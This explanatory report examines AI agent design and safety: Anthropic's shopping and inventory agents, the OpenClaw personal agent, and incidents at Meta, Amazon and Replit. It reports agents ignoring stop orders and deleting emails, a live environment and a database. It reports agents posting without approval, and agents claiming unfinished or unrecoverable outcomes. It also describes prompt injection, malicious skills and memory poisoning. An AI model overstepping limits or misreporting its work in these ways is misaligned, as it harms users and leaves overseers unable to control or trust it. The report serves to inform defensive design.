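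A long standing prompt costs less than it might seem to, because the model can read it from the cache at a tenth of the normal price. Storing text there costs 1.25 times the normal price. Shazal and Koen report that the best shops take 90% to 99% of their input from the cache. At 95%, if the shop stores all the new text, its average price for input is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.16

times the normal price.

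The blueprint uses more than one agent. A second agent reads the conversation in the background and saves lasting facts about the customer, such as shoe size. It sees only what the customer and the assistant wrote, so it can't save something from a product review as a fact about the customer. The merchant agent can also start a read-only subagent to analyse sales data.

### From a camping trip to the checkout

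Anthropic's launch announcement, *Building commerce agents with Claude*, gives the example of a customer who wants a tent, a sleeping bag and a stove for a weekend with two children. The blueprint would handle this request roughly as follows.

The harness first adds the customer's current page and any stored preferences. The model opens the planning skill and searches for all three products in a single round. The shop's existing search engine ranks the results, and the model chooses which ones suit a family. To show them, it calls a display tool with a list of product IDs. The shop's server fills in the names and prices, so a product card can't show a price that the model made up.

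If the customer then asks for "the second tent", the model can identify it because its call to the display tool is still in the conversation and lists the products in order. The model calls the cart tool to add the tent. When the customer is ready, it calls the checkout tool, which displays a summary of the cart and a button. The customer presses the button, and the shop's own checkout takes the payment.

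Nobody fixed the order of these steps in advance. The customer could have asked for a cheaper stove or where last month's order was, and the same agent would have answered with the cart and the earlier conversation still in its context. The agent can take every step except the final one.

### Limits in the software

The shopping agent reaches the shop's systems through functions that the shop provides. According to Anthropic's official guide, *Commerce agent*, none of these functions places an order or moves money. The model can still write "I've placed your order", but that statement would be false and the customer would not be charged.

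If the agent had an ordering function and a rule against using it, and broke that rule once in 100,000 conversations, a shop with a million conversations a month would get ten unwanted orders a month. Leaving the function out prevents these orders and takes very little convenience from customers, who press a button to pay in any online shop.

Withholding a tool prevents an action only if the agent's other tools can't perform it. An agent with a command line, an internet connection and the password to the payment system could place an order without a dedicated ordering tool.

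For the tools that the agent does have, the harness checks each request. In the blueprint, it checks how many items the cart would hold after the change. Suppose a ticket site allows four tickets per customer and the cart holds two. The agent can add two more, but the harness refuses a second request for two. If it checked only the size of each request, the cart could reach six. The harness also processes changes to a cart one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests for two tickets each could both be checked against a cart of two, and both would pass.

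The cart accepts only product IDs that the shop's server has returned in the same session. This blocks IDs that the model invented or someone planted in a review, but not a dishonest seller's own product, which has a genuine ID and may appear in the search results. The harness removes text that imitates a tool call or a customer's message, and the prompt forbids the model to act on instructions in a listing. A listing that makes false claims about its rivals might still get past both safeguards. The likely result is a bad product in the cart, where the customer can see it before paying.

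These limits reduce the damage a mistake can do, but they don't make mistakes much rarer. The agent can still recommend a tent that is too small or misdescribe the returns policy. An agent without a payment function can also still expose private data, because it reads order histories and stored preferences. Shazal and Koen tell shops to test whether a customer can get the agent to reveal someone else's data.

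The merchant agent has more power, because it proposes changes to the shop itself. If its user asks what to discount to clear last season's stock, it might propose 20% off a jacket. The software saves this as a staged change, checks it against the shop's limits on discounts and price moves, and shows a preview. The change takes effect only when a person approves it outside the conversation, for example with a button in the shop's management page. Anthropic states the rule as "An approval typed in chat approves nothing." This means the model can't mistake "sounds good" for consent, and an attacker can't approve a change by inserting text into the conversation.

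The software checks the limits again when it applies the change. If the shop has lowered its maximum discount to 15% in the meantime, the software refuses the 20% discount even though a person has approved it. For changes within the limits, the shop depends on that person reading the preview carefully.

An outside company, commercetools, has tried the blueprint on the software it sells for running online shops. In *Anthropic built the agents. We built the engine to run them on* (2026), it reports that one engineer connected the agents overnight and another took about two hours. It calls the remaining work, including permissions, approvals and audit records, "the expensive half". The company has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells that half, but the blueprint does leave most of that work to the shop. Its advice to start with a read-only agent is sensible in any case.

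According to Anthropic's launch announcement, carts grew by up to 35% at shops with Claude-based agents, and customers were 60% more likely to buy. The announcement gives no method or comparison group. "Up to" suggests that 35% was the best result. People who ask an assistant about tents may also be keener to buy one than people who are browsing. Larger carts also benefit the shop more than the customer. Neither figure compares one agent with a team, so we can't tell from them whether leaving out the specialists was a good decision.

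### The case for folding subagents into one agent

Shazal and Koen write that across several companies' systems, a single agent with skills "consistently" produced better results than a team of subagents or one agent with everything in its prompt, often at a lower cost and with less delay. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), by Diane Sarkis, cited the same comparisons but said the single agent "frequently" did better. Neither article gives scores, the number of companies or the test method for these comparisons. The only speed figure comes from an unnamed customer, whose single agent was about twice as fast as its earlier team. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports this figure from the October article.

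Anthropic's reasons are easier to assess, and the first is lost context. Helping a customer exchange a jacket for a larger size requires the order history, the catalogue and the current cart. A company can give every specialist agent access to all three or have the specialists pass the customer along. At each handoff, one agent summarises the conversation for the next and may leave out something important.

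Handing over work also adds seconds of delay and can multiply the number of tokens used. One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind its customer assistant and found it hard to make them all sound like the same brand.

Anthropic traces many of these designs to the organisation chart of the company building them. Each department builds an agent for its own subject, and an orchestrator sits above them. Shazal and Koen give the example of a shop manager who asks whether there is enough stock to cover a 15% markdown, which involves both pricing and inventory. If each department tests only its own agent, both agents can pass without anyone checking whether the manager gets a complete answer.

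The departments remain separate, however, even after their agents are merged. Cornelißen describes prompts to which every team has added its own rules until the rules contradict each other. With a single agent, one team's bad change also reaches every customer at once. Shazal and Koen recommend that one team own each skill, that every change come with tests, and that the shop be able to switch off each skill separately.

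Some developers advise the opposite. *Org Chart as Context Decomposition* says to "Draw the org chart first", because departments limit how much each worker has to think about. That could work where departments share little information, but the jacket return would involve three departments.

Anthropic's October article says that subagents are still worth using under any of three conditions:

- A single agent gets measurably worse because its context is too full.
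- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context window that can be thrown away afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its prompt contains conflicting instructions.

Anthropic's research system, which still uses subagents, meets the second condition. The third condition is less clear, because Anthropic also recommends skills for fixing conflicting instructions, so it makes sense to try skills first. Shazal and Koen add an exception for subjects with their own legal requirements. For example, a shop's pharmacy agent can take over the conversation completely until it finishes.

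Merging agents can remove useful checks. Cornelißen describes a merged support agent that was faster but started answering a question about a delivery date itself. The old system had handed the question to a shipping specialist, which was slow but ensured that the date was looked up. Anthropic suggests merging one specialist at a time and running every test task more than once. In one example, a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

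### StockPilot

Anthropic's most detailed public example is StockPilot, an inventory assistant for a fictional retailer. It is a 402-line agent meant for developers to take apart (Anthropic, 2026). An engineer named Will rebuilt it in a talk at the company's London developer event, and jc-aiwiki has detailed notes.

People had added rules and tools to StockPilot without rethinking its design. In one test, it had to forecast sales during a promotion. It found the normal sales, 12 units a day, and the correct multiplier, 3.1, but multiplied by 1.35 instead, so it forecast 16 units a day rather than 37. Two rules in different parts of the prompt contradicted each other. In another test, a subagent got the right answer but the orchestrator couldn't interpret it.

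Will moved the business rules into skills. Tessl's *cwc workshops*, a listing of the workshop's files, includes a skill called reorder-policy, which, according to its description, the agent should load for any question about restocking. Will also replaced the special-purpose tools with a command line and functions for reading and writing files. The agent could then write a short program to find products running low instead of reading the whole table. Will removed the subagents for ordering and report writing but kept the forecaster, because the conversation with the user might otherwise distort its forecasts.

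| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standing prompt | About 400 lines | 15 lines |
| Tools | 12, including three that started subagents | 3 |
| Subagents | 3 | 1 |
| Score on 12 test tasks | 62% | 92% |

Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026) gives the same two scores. Will had expected the old version to score 83%, as it had in an earlier test, but got 62% when rerunning the test. AI Learning still gives 83% as the starting point, which would reduce the improvement from 30 percentage points to nine. The test has 12 tasks, so each is worth about eight points.

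The result also probably overstates how much better the new design is, because Will used the failed tasks to decide what to change and then measured the improvement on the same tasks. The prompt, tools, subagents and platform all changed, so the final score can't show how much each change contributed.

*The Structure Is The Intelligence*, an outside rerun of the exercise with the same model throughout, made the changes in stages, which helps show what caused the improvement. Moving the rules into skills raised the score from 71% to 100% before any subagents were removed, so removing them can't have caused that gain. Loading skills only when needed can't have caused it either, because this first version put all five skill files into the prompt every time. Rewriting the rules probably raised the score by removing the contradictions. The score later fell to 92% because the agent saved a file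 where the test didn't look for it.

Cost is a fairer measure of the rerun's savings than token counts. The 12 tasks cost $8.97 at first, less than $3 after the changes to the prompt and tools, and 43 cents after the agent moved to Anthropic's Managed Agents platform. So at least 70% of the saving came before the move, although the article mainly credits the platform. Its headline figure is a 97% cut in tokens on the daily stock check, from 274,384 to 9,388, but the first number counts all the text sent to the model and the second counts what Anthropic billed after the move.

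The remaining subagent, the forecaster, also caused a problem. It stopped working when the rerun switched to a different supplier of model access, because it still had the old supplier's address. The main agent received an error and made the forecast itself at much greater expense, and the score dropped to 75%.

StockPilot has fewer tools than before but not necessarily less access, because a command line can do far more than a function that looks up a supplier. Anthropic's platform limits the damage by running the commands in a container that has no network access and can't alter the source data. In the shopping agent, the narrow tools limit the damage.

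### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice. It sells both the models and the platform StockPilot ended up on after its rebuild, and the October article promotes a kit for moving to a single agent. But teams of agents usually use more tokens than single agents, so a customer who follows the advice may well pay Anthropic less for each task.

The closest independent test, Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment, supports Anthropic's position. However, the orchestrator in its multi-agent team couldn't see the tool descriptions, which was an avoidable handicap.

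Two newer tests with coding agents found that subagents improve results slightly but cost much more. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 alone and in teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Instead of paying for a team, a buyer could pay for more reasoning by one agent.

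In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about one to five percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent achieved most of that extra gain after Zhang added one sentence telling it to examine a working copy of the program first. Subagents helped less with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked more of its own work. This supports Anthropic's claim that better models need less of this structure, at least in coding.

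Zhang also found that, in extended runs, an agent that regularly restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept its history. This matters less for a shop than for a week-long software project, because a customer's conversation is usually short and the agent needs to remember it.

Reports from individual companies are mixed. *Building an internal agent* describes a developer who often thought a company's internal agent needed subagents and found a more natural solution each time, but later used subagents in workflows controlled by code. By contrast, Cheesecake Labs' *Skills, Subagents, and the Orchestrator Pattern* describes a team whose agent had passed 150,000 tokens of context by the time it opened a third skill. The quality of the work was falling, and the skills couldn't run at the same time. The team lost three weeks to this design, then rebuilt the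 system in two days to run work in parallel.

That case is consistent with Anthropic's advice because it meets the first two conditions for using subagents. But it also shows a limit of skills. An agent opens a skill only when it needs it, but the skill's text then stays in the conversation. A shop assistant that handles a return, plans a holiday and compares phone contracts in one session could have the same problem, and the shop wouldn't discover it by testing only short conversations.

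## OpenClaw: a personal agent with broad access

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Unless the user restricts it, it can open any file and run any command that the user could. Anthropic's shopping agent, by contrast, can't place an order because the shop doesn't give it a function for doing so.

The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, and it became popular in late January 2026. Within days, it had attracted 2 million visitors and millions of installations, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hobbyists bought so many Mac Minis to run it on that the computers sold out. By August, it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. These figures show wide interest but not regular use, since starring a project takes one click and many of the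 installations may have gone unused.

### How it works

OpenClaw's gateway is a program that runs all the time on the user's machine. It connects a model of the user's choice to tools, stored files and messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so the user directs the agent by texting it. The main agent can also start subagents, as *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (2026) describes.

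The agent's memory is a set of text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness adds several files to the prompt in every round, including ones for the agent's personality, its operating instructions and facts about the user. The agent can edit all of them, even its own instructions.

OpenClaw can also act without a new message. By default, the gateway starts a round of the agent loop every 30 minutes. In this round, called a heartbeat, the model works through a checklist and contacts the user if something needs attention. Users can also schedule jobs, such as a briefing at seven every morning. They can add new abilities by installing skills, which work much like those in Anthropic's shop design. Dozens of skills come with the software, and users have contributed hundreds more to ClawHub, a public directory.

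### What users got from it

A fixed pipeline does the job its developers planned, while OpenClaw lets a user combine messages, calendar and files in ways no developer had to foresee. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list, then has the agent schedule the meetings and send the follow-up messages on that list.

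People have used OpenClaw to organise their schedules, monitor coding sessions and post to their websites and newsletters. One user claimed that the agent had registered a phone number by itself, connected it to a voice service and waited until morning to call. Such initiative seems unusual. The agents that Shapira and colleagues ran mostly asked people for detailed instructions, even after their owners told them to act on their own, and their scheduled jobs often failed to start.

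Hardly anyone has measured the value people get from OpenClaw. The largest study, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 in which people described their own experience. A model labelled what mattered to the writer of each post, such as independence, cost or privacy, and whether OpenClaw had provided it. About 45,000 of the posts also mentioned a result.

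| Result that the post described | Posts | Share in which the writer got what mattered to them |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the task went | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Cost | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Satisfied users often described saving time rather than getting better results. Users who complained about cost often objected to paying for work nobody had asked for. One user had been paying for 48 heartbeats a day, one every half hour, just to check whether anything was scheduled.

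The study counts posts rather than people, and nobody checked the writers' claims, so its percentages are not success rates. The 10.7% also doesn't measure how often OpenClaw causes harm, because people who write about risk are usually worried about it. Estimating OpenClaw's value would require records of the hours users save, the hours they spend on setup and supervision, and what they pay for the model.

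The closest thing to a measurement of how much work OpenClaw finishes comes from Wajo, which makes a competing personal assistant called Fo. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested both assistants on errands in a simulated world of businesses and people. OpenClaw completed 42% of the errands and Fo completed 71%. Even plain models with Wajo's tools and a one-sentence instruction completed between 50% and 64%.

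Wajo wrote the tasks, and OpenClaw lacked some of the tools they required, such as a list of unfinished jobs, so the gap might well be smaller on a neutral test. Still, OpenClaw's 42% rate is low for an agent that people use for errands without supervision.

### Where the danger comes from

OpenClaw is dangerous for much the same reason that it is useful. One agent reads private data, receives messages from strangers and can act. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a similar combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can leak its owner's data. *NanoClaw V2* (Cohen, 2026), an article about a rival to OpenClaw, adds that a stranger could also trick an agent into deleting emails or issuing a refund.

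The underlying problem is that the model receives the owner's request and a stranger's email as text in the same context window, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the owner's words as instructions. A pipeline that sorts refund requests also reads strangers' messages, but the worst it can do is put one in the wrong category.

OpenClaw's access makes any such mistake more serious. By default, the agent has all the privileges of the user account that installed it, including access to stored passwords and keys. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets the same access.

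Skills are another route for attacks because many come from strangers. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Harmful text can also end up in the agent's memory files and affect its behaviour weeks later, even after a restart.

That month, researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune reporter Goldman that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw for now.

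### Singapore's advice

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advised people on using OpenClaw rather than telling them to avoid it. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published on 14 May, groups the risks under five headings: immature software, weak access controls, exposure of sensitive data, third-party add-ons, and tampering with the agent's memory. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

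IMDA advises people to keep OpenClaw off any computer that holds sensitive data and not to use it for financial transactions. Each agent should have its own accounts instead of its owner's. Irreversible actions should need a person's approval, and software should enforce this where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The off switch should be somewhere the agent can't reach.

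IMDA also tells users to test these controls. For example, they can ask the agent to clean up a folder and check that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything.

IMDA also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent, so that a compromised agent can do less damage. Anthropic's case for merging specialists has a different aim, which is to give one agent all the information. Separating agents does lose some of that information. For example, a calendar agent that can't read email won't notice a message that moves a meeting.

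Following all of this advice makes the assistant much safer but less useful. IMDA acknowledges the trade-off and asks people to accept the risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting. The advice draws on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, but IMDA doesn't estimate how much each measure helps.

### Two weeks of trying to break the agents

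*Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, shows what can happen without most of those precautions. Shapira and colleagues set up OpenClaw agents with email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted use of a command line. The agents ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Each agent had an owner, but other people could message it too. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

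Several agents disclosed private information. One gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another revealed its fictional owner's bank account and Social Security numbers.

Agents also caused damage far out of proportion to the request. One agreed to protect a stranger's secret and deleted its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email containing it was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An agent that mistook an impostor for its owner erased its own memory files. After the two weeks, one agent sent a false accusation against a named person to its whole contact list.

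Two agents talked to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, which would cost a few dollars at most. Agents also started background processes with no end point and then reported that the job was done.

Some of the study's eleven main cases are not failures by an agent. In one case, two agents together worked out how to download research papers, and in another, the company behind Kimi cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects. In five further cases the agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge an email or to pass harmful instructions to other agents.

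The study can't show how often such failures occur. The researchers wanted to establish that they were possible, so they selected striking cases and didn't record every attempt that produced no failure. The Wajo test gives a rough rate for more ordinary situations, such as a user who asks what a friend thinks of a draft but hasn't agreed to send it. OpenClaw did something the user hadn't agreed to in 46 of 174 such runs (26%).

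The study also cannot show how a restricted OpenClaw would have behaved, because its agents had no limits on their tools. Each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which kept it away from the researchers' own computers but could not restrict the emails it sent or what it did with data it already had.

### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

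Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm, she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to her Mac Mini and shut down the processes. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

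Yue says the real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the conversation, a step called compaction, and that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. This is plausible, and it would explain why weeks of testing on a small inbox did not reveal the problem. If that inbox never filled the context window, longer testing might not have revealed it either.

Yue's diagnosis is still unconfirmed, because only the condensed history could show that the instruction was missing, and her posts don't include it. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* could not verify the incident, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also treats it as Yue's report. Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that out yet.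 A leftover instruction could have made matters worse.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent later admitted violating her instructions. The admission is weak evidence that the rule was in the agent's context during the deletions, because the agent was responding to her complaint, and a model can write such an apology whether or not it had the rule at the time.

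Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored messages that Yue sent during the deletion. PC Gamer cites a reply on X saying that OpenClaw aborts its work if the user sends only the word "stop". Yue never sent that word alone. If the reply is right, the emergency stop is badly designed, because the harness recognised one exact command and treated everything else as conversation. Her messages may then have waited in a queue, or the model may have received them and carried on.

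### Rules in conversation and rules in code

Yue's rule was a sentence in a conversation, so it worked only if the sentence stayed in the context window and the model obeyed it. OpenClaw had some protection against losing the rule because, according to Shapira and colleagues, the harness prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files before compaction. But the model decides what is important, and even a small chance of losing the rule at each compaction adds up over many of them.

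After the incident, the agent wrote a hard rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. If the harness adds that file to every prompt, compaction can no longer remove the rule. But the model can still disobey the rule, and the agent can edit the file.

A rule in code doesn't depend on the model to follow it. Yue only wanted suggestions, so a login that could read her mail but not delete it would have been enough. If she had wanted the agent to delete emails after she agreed, the harness could have held each deletion until she pressed a button. Removing a "delete" tool would achieve little because this agent worked through a command line, so the limit would have to cover the mail account itself.

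| Where the rule is | Does it survive compaction? | Does it hold if the model disobeys? |
|---|---|---|
| A message in the conversation | Not reliably | No |
| A memory file that the harness adds to every prompt | Yes | No |
| A login that can't delete mail | Yes | Yes |

Limits like this also take little of the user's attention. In the posts that Ma and colleagues read closely, users were content with limits they had set before the agent started, but complained when it stopped to ask about steps they had already approved.

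Wajo's test helps show how much rules in code add. Olieslagers and colleagues ran Fo with and without its guardrails, which either hold a message until the user approves it or remove private details from it. With the guardrails, Fo handled 94% of risky situations without a violation, compared with 88% without them, and completed about as many errands. The model still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the guardrail held them so that the user could reject them.

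The researchers then read every violation that their graders had flagged. They counted 5 clear harms in 173 runs without the code guardrails and none in 172 runs with them. Plain models had caused between 15 and 34 clear harms in about as many runs, so most of the improvement came from the rest of Fo's harness, including its instructions.

However, guardrails written in code only cover the cases someone anticipated. None covered accepting meetings on the user's behalf, and Fo kept doing so as readily as before. The privacy guardrail also removed something the user had wanted to share, such as travel dates, in most of the messages it changed.

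### What the newer designs promise

Since the incident with Yue's inbox, OpenClaw has revised its installation, memory, skills and security in version 2.0, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), and a non-profit foundation now runs the project. OpenClaw's documentation describes a setup that runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, separate from the gateway and its login details. Protected passwords can stay out of the model's context. Code enforces limits on tools regardless of what the model outputs, and an approval system denies any request it can't validate.

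Most of these safeguards protect only users who configure them. According to the same documentation, sandboxing and command approvals are off by default because the standard version is for one person who trusts the agent. A new user who accepts the defaults today still has an agent that can run commands without asking, as Yue's did.

Outside testing can reveal gaps in the protections that documentation describes. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw presented its sandbox as a core guarantee but relied entirely on the default settings of Docker, the software that provided the isolation, and didn't check for settings that would undo that isolation. The sandbox could therefore work well in ordinary use but fail if someone changed the configuration. The developers fixed this with almost 700 lines of new code.

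By late August 2026, OpenClaw had published 647 security advisories. As explained in its documentation, this number is not a safety score, because it partly reflects how many people are looking for faults. The Wajo test is more informative about behaviour, but its 26% violation rate applies to the default setup of a September version, and the hardened setup could do considerably better.

NanoClaw, Cohen's alternative, puts each agent in its own container, lets it act freely inside, and places the controls at the container's boundary. Cohen argues that software can't tell whether a command is harmful from the command alone. For example, deleting a folder is destructive if the folder holds the user's work, but harmless if the agent created it a minute earlier.

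A separate vault holds the passwords and adds them to requests that the rules allow, so the agent never sees them. For sensitive requests, the vault can first require a person's approval through a messaging app. Cohen also recommends separating agents by what they can access. A research agent has internet access but no sensitive data, while an action agent has the data but no internet access. If the action agent needs a fact from the web, a person approves both the question and the answer. The software reduces the answer to short, plain text.

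This design uses a team of agents to keep private data and untrusted content apart, rather than to speed up work. It gives up some of OpenClaw's convenience, because a request that combines web pages with private files needs several approvals. Cohen accepts that people approve requests without thinking if the requests lack context, and that constant interruptions make it hard to get work done. Even so, Cohen writes that the design can "effectively solve" the conflict between capability and safety, which is a strong claim without test results.

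*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) provides some outside evidence. Its researchers reported attacks on several agents to the agents' makers. NanoClaw replied in May that the attack on its agent was not a vulnerability, because its design assumes that anyone who can reach an agent can take all the data the agent has, and the intrusion had stayed inside the container. By the maker's account, the isolation in that case protected the rest of the computer but not the agent's data.

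For a personal assistant, that data may be what matters most. A container around Yue's agent would not have saved her emails, because the agent's mailbox login allowed it to delete them. NanoClaw's vault might have saved them, but only if someone had marked deletion as needing approval.

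## Incidents at Amazon and Meta: wide permissions and a missing approval

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email harmed one person. Companies also run agents on systems that many people share, and in the winter of 2025–26 such agents contributed to an outage at Amazon and a security breach at Meta. Neither company has published its internal report, so outsiders know about the incidents only from official statements, leaked documents and employees who talked to journalists.

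### An outage in Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers were using. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings that the system ran on, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

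The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says that the disruption affected only this service, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was in mainland China. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a different duration, and it neither confirms nor denies the deletion in its public statement.

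Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. Kiro therefore had the engineer's overly broad permissions.

Two approval steps could have stopped the deletion. By default, Kiro asks its user before taking any action, though users can change this. Amazon hasn't said whether Kiro asked this time, but a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Changes like this also normally need a colleague's approval, but the engineer was able to go ahead without it. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, and given staff more training.

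The Financial Times also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

### Bad advice on Meta's forum

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, staff could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that Meta gave it the company's second-highest severity rating.

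Meta says "no user data was mishandled". A source said there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, compared the agent to OpenClaw but said it ran in a secure development environment. The agent could post on the forum but made no technical change itself. Since it was able to post without approval, software evidently didn't enforce the approval requirement, which may have been only an instruction or an expectation.

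Enforcing the approval requirement might not have prevented the breach. The engineer would have had to notice that the advice was wrong, and according to The Verge, it is unclear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway. A check on the change that exposed the data would have been more useful, because it would also catch bad advice from a colleague or a manual. There were additional causes, according to Meta's internal report, but the press accounts don't include them.

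The breach also shows that permission boundaries restrict what an agent does, but not what people do on its advice. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". In a similar case at Amazon that month, one of several outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, according to the company, which then updated its guidance to staff.

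Meta fixed the exposure, but the reports mention no change to the agent or its approvals. Meta has since launched a consumer agent called Muse. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts from employees who received messages apparently meant for other people. When Muse reminded one employee about a private message in another app, a colleague replied that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

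### Replit's deleted database

An earlier accident led to a clearer change in design. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Nolan (2025) also covered the deletion in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*.

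According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, including eleven times in capital letters. As with Yue's inbox, the instruction existed only in the conversation. The agent also claimed that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin eventually got it back.

The app used the same database for testing and for live data, so any experiment could damage real records. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Later that month, Replit began giving apps separate test and live databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

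According to Replit's documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. It can still affect the live database indirectly, because if it removes a column from the test database, publishing the app removes that column from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user to approve them, so this safeguard depends on the user reading the warning.

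### Human error or agent error?

Amazon blames the AWS outage on "user error, not AI error". It says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and that AI was involved only by coincidence. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a strong interest in people accepting this explanation. One way to test it is to check which safeguards would have stopped a person from doing the same thing.

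| Incident | Safeguard | Would it have stopped the agent? | Would it have stopped a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A role that can't delete the live environment | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | A colleague's approval | If the colleague saw the danger | If the colleague saw the danger |
| Meta | Approval before the agent posts | If the engineer saw the mistake | No, because it applies only to the agent |
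| Meta | A check on changes to data access | If it caught the change | If it caught the change |
| Replit | A live database closed to development work | Yes | Yes |

Amazon is right about the remedy, because a role with narrower permissions would have blocked the command whether Kiro or an engineer issued it. Amazon added peer review only after the incident, which is weak evidence for or against its claim of user error, since companies also use peer review to catch human mistakes. The Decoder writes that the late addition fits poorly with that claim.

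The reason the usual second approval didn't apply matters more, but it isn't clear from the public statements. If the misconfigured role removed the requirement, an engineer working by hand could have made the same change alone, which supports Amazon's account. If the requirement didn't apply because an AI tool was doing the work, Amazon's rules for agents were part of the cause.

Even if a person could have made the same mistake, the agent may have made it more likely. The expected number of accidents is

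tasks × chance that permissions are too wide × chance of a destructive action when they are

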